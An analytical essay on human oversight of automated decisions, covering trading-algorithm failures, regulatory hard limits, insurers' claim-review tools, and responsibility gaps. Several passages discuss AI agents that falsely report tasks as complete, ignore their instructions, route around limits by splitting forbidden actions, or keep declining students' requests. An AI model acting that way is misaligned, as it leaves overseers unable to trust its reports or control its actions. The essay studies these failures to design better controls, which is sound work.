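The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader stopped it. It sold so little of the total partly because it was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day, which gave people time to react. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 9:07, about ten minutes after entering the orders, then found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10:30. Sales averaged about $100 million a minute, so the algorithm probably sold about $350 million of the shares in those last three and a half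 minutes.

Two other teams should have noticed sooner. One was covering for absent colleagues and received 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds, but did not pass them on. As share prices fell, its members called other trading desks and read the news to find out why. The other team's software filtered out nearly all the alerts, and the team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the sale starting. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators together fined it about £61.6 million.

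Lack of time explains why the sale went on for so long, but not why it started. Nothing would have been sold until the trader clicked to approve it, so the trader could have taken an hour to read the warnings. The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket without depending on anyone's attention. A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and the London desk got one eleven days after the incident.

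### Hard limits and kill switches

Regulators have responded to such failures by requiring firms to decide in advance which orders a computer must block. The SEC adopted the American rule before the Knight case, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), and later described its $12 million settlement with Knight as the first enforcement action under that rule (SEC, 2013).

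The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires a broker's controls to be reasonably designed to prevent mistaken orders "by rejecting orders that exceed appropriate price or size parameters". The controls must also reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a credit or capital limit. With narrow exceptions, they must be "under the direct and exclusive control of the broker or dealer". The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

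The EU's more detailed technical standard, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017), requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange. It also requires a kill switch that lets a firm immediately cancel "any or all of its unexecuted orders" in an emergency. The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that does not report to that trader must both watch the trading as it happens. Their systems must produce alerts within five seconds of an event.

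At Knight's average rate, an alert that took five seconds to appear would have come after about 7,400 trades. A kill switch cannot reverse completed trades, so Citigroup's trader could cancel the rest of the basket but not the $1.4 billion of sales. Pre-trade limits can prevent such damage, while alerts and kill switches can only reduce it once a fault has started.

The EU standard also requires a throttle. After an algorithm has repeated its strategy a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. A throttle therefore replaces a veto window with an approval gate when something may be going wrong. Knight's router made about 19,000 trades for each customer order. A throttle that stopped it at 1,000 trades per order would have prevented about 95% of those trades, as long as it did not rely on the counter that had failed.

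In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, explained how it expects firms to apply these rules in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). ESMA does not count a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. Traders should also not be able to get round a hard block by splitting a large order into smaller ones. Firms should make soft blocks harder to dismiss, for example by requiring the trader to re-enter the order details. If Citigroup's system had asked for the basket's value in dollars, the trader would presumably have typed 58 million, and the system could have compared that with $196 billion.

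ESMA also says that if a computer sets the price, timing or quantity of an order, the trading is algorithmic and the rules apply, even when a person authorises every order before it is sent.

### Who sets the limits

A hard limit works without anyone's attention during a trade. It gives control to whoever chose the number, perhaps years earlier, and somebody has to keep checking that it still makes sense. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. The firm raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the incident in May 2022. The FCA found that the old threshold would have suspended more of the mistaken orders.

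Choosing the limit also involves a trade-off. Citigroup's New York desk had a limit of $4 billion on a basket, which would have stopped the $444 billion error but let through a basket almost 70 times as large as the trader intended. A much lower limit would have blocked legitimate trades, and traders would have pressed for exceptions. Limits of this kind are therefore better at preventing disasters than at catching ordinary mistakes, which someone still has to notice.

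The EU standard allows a firm to submit an order that its limits have blocked, but only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. This is a sensible use of human approval, because the approver sees only a few unusual orders and already knows that each has broken a limit.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate pre-trade controls, but some had not properly defined or documented who was responsible for them. Some firms that used other companies' algorithms did not have a good technical understanding of how those companies had developed them.

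The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, reports a related problem in *Market Access Rule*. Some brokers take no part in setting the limits on their orders and leave this to an exchange or trading platform. These brokers keep formal authority over their limits, but the exchange or platform has the real authority.

For the same reason, ESMA holds that a firm using a supplier's algorithm remains fully responsible for it and must be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. If a deployer has to ask the developer to stop the system in an emergency, the system keeps running until the developer acts.

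### Permission requests from AI agents

An AI agent that edits software or answers email usually works more slowly than Knight's router, but a person cannot check every step without losing most of the benefit of delegating. Many agents therefore ask for permission only before certain steps, such as deleting a file or sending a message. Each request is an approval gate, but it can feel to the user like one of Citigroup's soft blocks, a box to click through to finish a task.

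Suppose an agent asks a user for permission 200 times a day, and two of the requests are dangerous. Reading each one for 30 seconds would take the user 100 minutes, 99% of it spent on harmless requests. Now suppose the deployer confines the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage, and lets it take 160 of the harmless steps there without asking. The user then has a better chance of judging the other 40 requests well, because they take only 20 minutes to read and one in 20 is dangerous instead of one in 100.

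The deployer has more control than before because it settles most cases in advance through its rules. It can also make more mistakes, and if one of the 160 steps turns out to be dangerous, no person will see it before it happens.

### The secretary agent

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* develops this approach with the example of an agent that manages email for the head of a research group. The agent sorts messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If the head approved each action, the agent would save little time.

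Approving each action would also miss the worst problem in the example. The agent keeps declining students' requests for supervision because these requests tend to arrive at short notice and clash with earlier commitments. Each refusal has a good reason, but together they break the professor's commitment to her students.

Suppose that in one week the agent declines 9 of 12 requests from students and 12 of 60 from everyone else. Someone who approves the refusals one at a time sees 21 reasonable decisions. The problem appears only when someone compares the refusal rates, which are 75% for students and 20% for everyone else. Unlike Knight's losses, which came too fast for people to stop, this harm is slow enough to stop, but people can't notice it from any single decision.

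The paper's answer is a "normative agenda", a written statement of the conditions under which the agent works. It has four kinds of content:

- purposes, such as keeping up with correspondence, and which purpose comes first when two conflict;
- boundaries on what the agent may do, such as which files it may send and to whom;
- considerations for cases that the rules do not settle, such as the importance of supervising students;
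- escalation triggers, which tell the agent when to stop and ask a person.

After the agent has worked for a while, the professor inspects what it did and revises the agenda. She may discover commitments she had never thought to write down, such as wanting supervision requests to count for more than routine meetings.

Boundaries and escalation triggers closely resemble trading limits and throttles. Considerations are harder because they have no obvious equivalent in trading. A computer can check whether an order exceeds $4 billion, but deciding whether a meeting matters to a student's progress takes judgment, and the same fact can count for or against an action depending on the situation. For this part of the agenda, the professor depends on the agent to understand what she meant.

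### How advance control fails

The paper identifies four ways in which this kind of oversight can fail, and the trading cases offer rough parallels to three of them.

*Specification failure* means the person in charge left out something important. The professor did not mention supervision, and Citigroup's London desk had no limit on the total value of a basket.

*Translation failure* means that the system does not turn the instructions into a form that can guide its actions. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account, but the router was not connected to that limit.

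*Inspection failure* means that nobody properly reads the record of what the system did, or the record is unreadable. Knight's 97 emails are an example, although they arrived before the losses, and acting on them could have prevented those losses.

*Compliance failure* means the agent does not follow the agenda while it works. Neither trading case has a clear parallel, since Citigroup's algorithm sold shares exactly as its designers intended and Knight's router ran the code on its servers. This failure may be the most serious one for AI agents. The paper cites a study by Shapira and colleagues that tested working agents and found that some reported a task as complete when it was not. A professor who relied on such an agent's own summary would inspect the wrong record, so the log has to come from a source the agent cannot write to.

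The type of failure determines who can fix it. The professor can rewrite an incomplete agenda or read the logs more carefully, but only the developer, or sometimes the deployer, can repair an agent that ignores its instructions.

### Is advance control an illusion?

Written agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions can make it look as though someone is in charge even if none of them affects what the agent does. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* accepts that this can happen. It claims that its requirements make the illusion of control easier to detect, but not that they prevent it.

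Knight is good evidence for the critic. Its compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the market access rule. Eight senior employees signed statements for the chief executive, who signed the annual certification less than five months before the losses. But the SEC found that the initial review had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The certification stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied, and the chief executive did not notice the difference.

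A better check is to change a limit and see whether the system's behaviour changes. Knight could have sent its router test orders that would take the account past $2 million, and would have found that nothing stopped them. The test has to cover the whole chain. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time instead of following a trade through all of them. The professor could test the secretary agent by forbidding it to send a dummy manuscript, having a colleague ask for it in several ways, and seeing whether the agent ever sends it.

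Unlike a fixed trading program, an AI agent can look for another way to finish its task when a limit blocks the first. An instruction in an agent's agenda is therefore closer to a soft block than to a hard one. ESMA's test for traders seems right for agents too: a limit is hard only if the agent cannot override it, directly or by splitting a forbidden action into permitted pieces. Withholding access to a folder of manuscripts passes that test if the agent has no other route to the files, but telling the agent not to open the folder fails it.

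This answers part of the objection, because the person who withholds access controls whether the agent sends the manuscripts without having to watch it. But hard limits work only for things that a computer can recognise or block. The professor can stop the agent from opening a folder much more reliably than she can make it treat students fairly. For fairness, she has to rely on the agent's judgment and her own inspections.

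Relying on inspections also assumes that the first mistakes will be tolerable. A professor who discovers after a week that her agent has turned away nine students can apologise and see them the next week. Knight lost $460 million on the first morning and had no chance to try again. It had installed the new code in stages over several days, but the gradual rollout gave no warning because the programme that used the code did not begin until 1 August.

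The FCA found that trading firms reduced this risk by sending small pilot trades to the live market and studying the results before letting a new algorithm trade normally. The professor could introduce her agent in similar stages. It could only draft replies at first, then send routine ones, and start declining meetings only after she has compared its choices with her own. The limit on manuscripts must apply from the first day, because she cannot take back a manuscript once the agent has sent it.

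## The firm's control over the approver

A deployer can affect its staff's approvals by setting the conditions they work under, much as the person who sets a limit for a trading algorithm affects orders they will never see. The deployer chooses the AI system, the threshold at which one recommendation turns into another, and what happens when nobody responds. It also decides how many cases each approver handles, how long they have for each, how much effort it takes to disagree, and what goes on their record.

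The firm's control over the approver is control by setting terms. A firm has this control when it can change what its approvers decide across many cases by changing their working conditions, without making any of the decisions itself. One way to test for it is to change a single condition while keeping the approver, the cases and the AI system the same, and see whether the decisions change.

### One doctor, four caseloads

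Suppose the doctor in the invented hospital has 50 hours a month for the tool's recommendations. Reading a file carefully and signing it takes ten minutes, and signing it unread takes one. The tool is still wrong in 5% of cases. A careful reading catches 80% of the tool's errors and, to keep the example simple, never leads the doctor to refuse a correct recommendation. The doctor has to deal with every file by the end of the month and reads as many as time allows.

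| Files per month | Files read carefully | Wrong recommendations | Errors caught | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 222 | 50 | 9 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 111 | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 0% |

The doctor has the right to refuse any recommendation in every row. When a manager raises the caseload from 300 to 3,000, the doctor keeps that right but goes from stopping most errors to stopping none. Every extra signature takes a minute away from reading, so the doctor catches fewer errors even as more occur.

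In Aghion and Tirole's account of overload, the boss chooses how many subordinates to have, whereas the doctor does not choose the caseload. Some of the doctor's lost control goes to the developer and to whoever set the tool's threshold, because their recommendations now take effect unread. But the hospital could restore the 80% rate by sharing the 3,000 files among ten doctors, so it has more control than anyone else over how many errors get through, even if its managers never open a file.

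The effort needed to disagree has a similar effect. A hospital can make a recommendation too hard to refuse, just as Citigroup made a warning too easy to dismiss. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a 15-minute form, a doctor with two minutes per file loses the time for about seven other files with each refusal. What the hospital records also matters. Suppose it counts the beds that stay full after a doctor refuses a discharge, but doesn't follow up patients who go home too early and end up in another hospital. Its records then show the downside of each refusal but miss many wrong approvals.

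### Cigna's PxDx review

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, uses a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") to review certain claims after treatment. The system checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the test or procedure appropriate. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna, to sign the denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

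*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes internal Cigna documents about this process. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Spending two minutes on each would have taken more than 4,000 hours, but those two months contain only 1,416.

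Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records and signed denials in batches. Each month, the doctors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. Cigna wanted speed to save money. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to review them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that this would let it deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim, and it added the test. In one corporate document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

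Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody loses care, because the review happens after treatment. It denied that doctors reject claims without examining them. It later told Becker's, a health industry publication, that it "categorically" disagreed with ProPublica's description. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit summarise their positions, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said that its medical directors check the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

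### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used targets to influence employees who prepared cases for the final approver. Ross and Herman (2023) reported this in a series for the health news outlet STAT, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. UnitedHealth's subsidiary NaviHealth has a program called nH Predict, which compares a patient with records of six million earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need rehabilitation in a nursing home. It serves Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide publicly funded cover, mostly to people over 65.

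A case manager runs nH Predict, collects the medical records, and either asks for more days or recommends that the insurer stop paying. A NaviHealth doctor then makes the final decision. In 2022 NaviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of nH Predict's estimated total days. In 2023 it narrowed this to less than 1%. Under that target, if the program predicted a combined 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101 days.

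One case manager had 27 patients, and as many as 40 in a recent week. If each of the 27 had a predicted stay of 17 days, the case manager would have fewer than five extra days to share among them, plus any days that other patients didn't use. Ross and Herman mention a patient whose predicted stay was 13.2 days but who had a prescription for another 16 days of intravenous medicine. Those 16 days are more than three times the extra days available for all 27 patients.

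Former employees said they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the length-of-stay target, and that managers questioned whether employees who repeatedly asked for longer stays needed retraining. One case manager said NaviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including that target, and for filing documents late. The doctors who made the final decisions were apparently a weak safeguard. When staff complained in 2021 that one doctor kept overturning recommendations for more care, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading" everything they sent.

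The doctor therefore had formal authority over the denial, but the target affected which requests reached the doctor. If a case manager never asks for an extension, the doctor has only the predicted date to approve. This is a form of agenda control, though the target applied to the case manager, who set the agenda.

UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to deny care or rewards employees for doing so. It says that medical directors make adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria. A NaviHealth spokesperson did not dispute that the 1% target existed, but called it one of several measures, based on company-wide data. The spokesperson said that supervisors would look into why someone missed the target and would not apply it to an individual patient's care. NaviHealth says in *KFF Health News' Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* that its predictions "are estimates only".

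### What the lawsuits have and have not established

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 and UnitedHealth in Minnesota that November. Neither case has reached trial, and no court has found that either company's software replaced its doctors.

The most important ruling against Cigna so far concerns its insurance plans' promise that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx complied because a doctor signed each denial. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that a plan with such a promise does not let an algorithm decide just because a medical director "pushes the button". But a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss generally has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are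 true, including the 1.2-second figure, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

The judge also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. He found no genuine dispute that three of the six plaintiffs, including the first-named plaintiff, had never had a claim go through PxDx. The other three could continue with claims that Cigna had broken its duties to plan members. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides proposed 29 October as the date for the plaintiffs to ask to represent everyone in their position. The court had already set the trial for 30 November 2027.

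The UnitedHealth case also depends largely on a promise. The company's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, and the plaintiffs say that nH Predict made them instead. Federal law blocked several of their other claims. A judge left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). She ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's purpose, its internal AI Review Board, and the pay, evaluation and discipline of the staff who recommend care. These documents should be much better evidence about the target than interviews with a few former employees.

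The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but new managers or stricter policies could also have caused it, and it doesn't show which denials were wrong.

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate is weaker still. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), the figure comes from the lawsuit and is the share of appealed denials that patients won. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed, also according to the lawsuit. On those numbers, appeals overturned roughly two denials in every 1,000, and nobody independently checked the other 998. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure is poor evidence of the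 error rate among the rest.

The parties are still collecting evidence. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026), the patients' lawyers opposed UnitedHealth's August attempt to add a new defence. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a larger group, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

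### California's SB 1120

California responded to such practices with Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect on 1 January 2025. It prohibits an insurer's AI or other software from denying, delaying or changing care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software must not base its output solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators may inspect it.

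California already required a licensed professional to make these decisions, and the plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on that older rule. SB 1120 also specifies what the professional has to consider, which a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim could hardly do. This requirement makes it easier to detect doctors who sign without reviewing a claim, because a regulator can check whether they opened the patient's records.

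SB 1120 sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case, and it does not prohibit targets for agreeing with the software. An insurer that gave its doctors the full record but only three minutes to read it would have a much better legal argument than one whose doctors saw no record, even though its doctors might catch few more errors. Regulators would learn more if insurers had to report caseloads, review times and how often doctors depart from the software's output.

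SB 1120 would also do little about nH Predict, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. The federal agency that runs Medicare told Ross and Herman that insurers may use software to predict a patient's length of stay, but may not end care based on the prediction alone. Under that rule too, an insurer can always point to a clinician who reassessed the patient, so someone has to find out what the clinician was free to conclude.

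### Can a firm be in control?

A firm such as Cigna or a hospital can control an approver only through people. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the difficulty of identifying anyone who is responsible for a decision when many officials contribute to it, which he called the problem of many hands. He wrote about governments, but the insurance cases fit his description well. A former Cigna official who helped conceive PxDx said his team sent the idea to the legal department, which approved it. Other employees decided which tests to add, and the medical directors signed the denials. At NaviHealth, a case manager told angry families that she was only a messenger and that a doctor made the final decision, but the doctor relied on a file she had prepared.

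Thompson wanted to judge each official by their own contribution. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can itself be an agent if it has views about the world and aims, and can act on them consistently. Their main reason is that an organisation's views can differ from those of its members.

Suppose three hospital managers have to decide whether to cut the time per file from ten minutes to two. They agree they should do so only if the tool is accurate enough and doctors could still catch serious errors.

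| Manager | Is the tool accurate enough? | Could doctors still catch serious errors? | Cut the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote on the two reasons and follow the result, the hospital cuts the time although two of the three managers oppose it. If they vote directly on the cut, the hospital rejects it while officially accepting both reasons for it. Either way, you cannot work out the hospital's position by asking each manager about the cut and counting the answers. List and Pettit conclude that a group that wants consistent views has to manage them as a group.

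They also explain how a group could control what an individual does. When water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks, one molecule breaks it, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a doctor who objects to signing unread files can resign, but the hospital's policy still determines that someone will sign them, because the hospital hires a replacement who does.

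One could object that some policies emerge without anyone choosing them. Suppose a hospital's finance department raises the caseload to balance the budget, its software team adds an "approve all" button to save time, and its quality department publishes each doctor's refusal rate to encourage consistency. Each change looks reasonable, but together they produce a process in which nobody reads the files. It would be strange to say the hospital chose this process when no person or committee considered it.

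I think the objection shows that a firm's influence is not always control. The hospital controls the combined policy only if someone acting for it can find out what the three changes do together and can reverse them. A committee that sees the review times and can overrule all three departments would meet this standard. If the committee does nothing after seeing that doctors spend two seconds on each file, the policy has become the hospital's choice even though nobody planned it.

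The objection applies less well to the two insurers, if the reporting is accurate. In a presentation on the nerve test, Cigna compared the savings with the "negative customer experience" it expected, then went ahead. NaviHealth wrote its 1% target into staff performance documents. People in both firms considered and chose these terms, although they may not have foreseen every effect on the approvers.

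### What the developer still controls

A deployer works under terms too, because the developer usually keeps some control after supplying a model. The developer can change the model's behaviour with an update, train it to refuse certain requests, or prohibit certain uses by contract. How much control it has depends partly on where the model runs. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can change or withdraw it at any time. If the deployer runs a copy, the developer may need the deployer's cooperation to change it, although the effects of earlier training remain. A deployer can still break a usage rule, but it may lose access to the model for doing so.

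The AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the US government now calls the Department of War, are in a dispute over this remaining control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the background from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses, and it refused. In March, he formally declared that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

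On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting, to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems, by its own staff or by contractors, was a national-security risk covered by the law.

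On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says that the Secretary denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with a decision by a federal court in northern California on a parallel designation. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The request was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would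 probably agree to rehear the case.

The appeals court decided that the department had enough support for its conclusion about risk, which is much easier to establish than that Anthropic could alter a particular military operation. It did not measure how much control Anthropic has. But if Anthropic is right that the ruling requires no evidence of hostility or bad motive, a supplier can count as a risk because of what it could do, whatever it intends. This seems right as a description of control, since a supplier that could change or withdraw a model can affect its customer's plans without doing either. It doesn't by itself show that the government was entitled to exclude Anthropic, because many suppliers can update their products, and a rule that counts this ability as a risk could apply to most of them.

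In the dispute, Anthropic could refuse to supply Claude without its two restrictions, and the Pentagon could stop using Claude, but neither could make the other accept its terms. A small hospital that depends on one vendor would be in a much weaker position than the Pentagon, because it could not negotiate the vendor's rules or easily replace its product.

### When targets replace judgment

Managers at Cigna or UnitedHealth could reply that this is ordinary management. Every employer sets workloads, and doctors without targets may be slow, inconsistent or wasteful. Ross and Herman report that nursing homes used to earn large profits by keeping patients as long as possible, and one former NaviHealth employee supported the algorithm because it helped patients get home sooner. An approver has to work under some terms, so setting them can't be wrong in itself.

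An approver with a good reason to disagree needs to be able to act on it. Suppose the invented hospital requires its doctors to agree with the tool 99% of the time. They can then refuse only ten of the 1,000 recommendations, so even a doctor who correctly identified all 50 errors would have to let 40 of them through. A 90% target would allow 100 refusals, enough to correct every error. An agreement target replaces the doctor's judgment when it is higher than the tool's accuracy. A target for results, such as how many patients return within a month, leaves the doctor free to decide when the tool is wrong, though it can encourage other bad habits, such as keeping patients in hospital longer than necessary.

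NaviHealth's target applied to the total number of days, so a case manager could in principle balance a long stay against a short one. But a 1% margin is narrow enough for luck to matter. Suppose nH Predict is right on average, individual stays typically differ from its predictions by about eight days (the standard deviation), and a case manager handles 500 patients a year with an average predicted stay of 17 days. Chance alone would put the case manager over a 3% limit in about 8% of years, and over a 1% limit in about 32%. A case manager who wanted to be safely within the limit would have to push for stays shorter than the predictions. The target may have guided judgment if supervisors excused case managers whose patients needed more time, as NaviHealth says, but it largely replaced judgment if supervisors disciplined them anyway. The personnel documents in the UnitedHealth case could help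 to show which happened.

The effect of a default also depends on whether the approver can question it. Radiologists in the Swedish trial had a strong instruction to recall the 1% of women at highest risk, but they also had the scans in front of them and could act on what they saw. The same written instruction has a very different effect on an approver who lacks the time or information to question it.

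Cigna has a better defence than the 1.2 seconds suggests. If its policy excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, a computer can apply that rule as well as a doctor can, and reading the whole file would mostly add cost. But some patients don't fit the rule. ProPublica reported on a man whose doctor ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. Cigna denied the claim and, on appeal, said his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test had found one. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the records and judged the test medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. A medical director who spent a few minutes on the file might have reached the same conclusion at the start. Cigna can argue openly for deciding such claims by rule, but then the people who maintain the list are making the medical decision, and the doctor who signs in bulk adds almost nothing to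 it.

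## Meaningful human control and the responsibility gap

When several people and an AI system share a decision, it may lead to a harm for which no person seems to have had enough control or knowledge to be fairly held responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps* describes it as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories assign and the amount that people strongly feel someone should bear. Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist. Others want to prevent them by designing systems that remain under "meaningful human control", which requires more than a person's approval.

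### The argument for a gap

In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, pointed out that people traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. But if the machine learns, they may be unable to predict its behaviour, and Matthias concluded that they then cannot be responsible for it. Society must either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

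1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. For some harms that AI systems cause, nobody had that control and foresight.
3. Nobody is morally responsible for those harms.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies this reasoning to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. If such a weapon commits what would normally be a war crime, Sparrow considers whether its designers, the officer who ordered its use or the weapon itself could be responsible, and rejects all three. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less its designers determine what it does. The officer would sometimes be blamed for actions "over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). Nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow adds the premise that a just war requires someone to be responsible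 for each death, and concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

### Did nobody have control?

People can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing each instance, which weakens the second premise. The hypothetical hospital cannot predict which 50 of the tool's 1,000 recommendations will be wrong. But if it knows that about 5% are wrong and uses the tool anyway, it can foresee that some patients will go home too early. Matthias's argument works better for failures that nobody had reason to expect. Suppose the tool passes every reasonable test, and then a new drug comes into use that makes very ill patients' blood results look healthy. The developer, the hospital and the doctor may all have acted sensibly.

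People can also be responsible for a harm because of a choice they made earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but could have avoided drinking before driving. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke similarly answers Sparrow by looking for responsibility along the whole military chain of command instead of in a single designer or officer.

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, doubts that AI creates a separate problem. On this view, the responsibility gap is either the old problem of many hands or a question about whether groups such as firms can be responsible, depending on how we think of AI agency. If that is right, a badly designed paper checklist could create the same gap in a hospital.

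### Kiener's abundance of responsibility

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects the first premise. His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child in an accident he could not have foreseen. Even so, it would be callous of him to call it bad luck and say that it had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver is morally answerable, which means that he owes the family an account of what he did. That account can be as short as saying that he did his best and failed for reasons beyond his control.

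On Kiener's view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. They don't have to be at fault. Suppose a patient goes home too early and dies. The engineers who built the tool, the testers who approved it, the manager who set the threshold and the doctor who signed the discharge all contributed, and all had a duty to protect patients. Kiener would say each of them is answerable for the whole death, because sharing responsibility with others doesn't reduce anyone's own. He excludes people whose mistake would have caused the harm if another mistake had not caused it first.

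Kiener therefore sees an abundance of responsibility where Matthias sees a gap. This creates a dilemma, because demanding answers from everyone who contributed to an AI system's mistake is impractical, but picking a few of them is arbitrary and unjust. Kiener's proposed solution builds on an idea he explored in *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?*, that suitable people can take responsibility by declaring that they do. Once someone has volunteered, others can fairly demand answers from that person. A hospital could ask a senior doctor to take responsibility before it starts using the tool. If it waits for a death and then picks whoever signed the file, it may turn that person into a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame despite having had little control.

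An obvious objection is that people who worry about a gap want someone to blame, and a blameless lorry driver can't be that person. Kiener replies that a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. There is no gap in the case of the planets' movements, for example, because nobody thinks that anyone should be responsible for them. He challenges his critics to explain why we would still need blame once we had a fair system for demanding answers, although he accepts blame where the answers reveal a fault.

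This reply is only partly convincing. A family that hears four people explain that they did their best may reasonably feel that something is missing. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to, since many people can owe an explanation for a death even if nobody deserves blame for it. Oimann and Tollon (2024) observe that researchers in this debate often talk past each other because they do not state their assumptions about what responsibility is.

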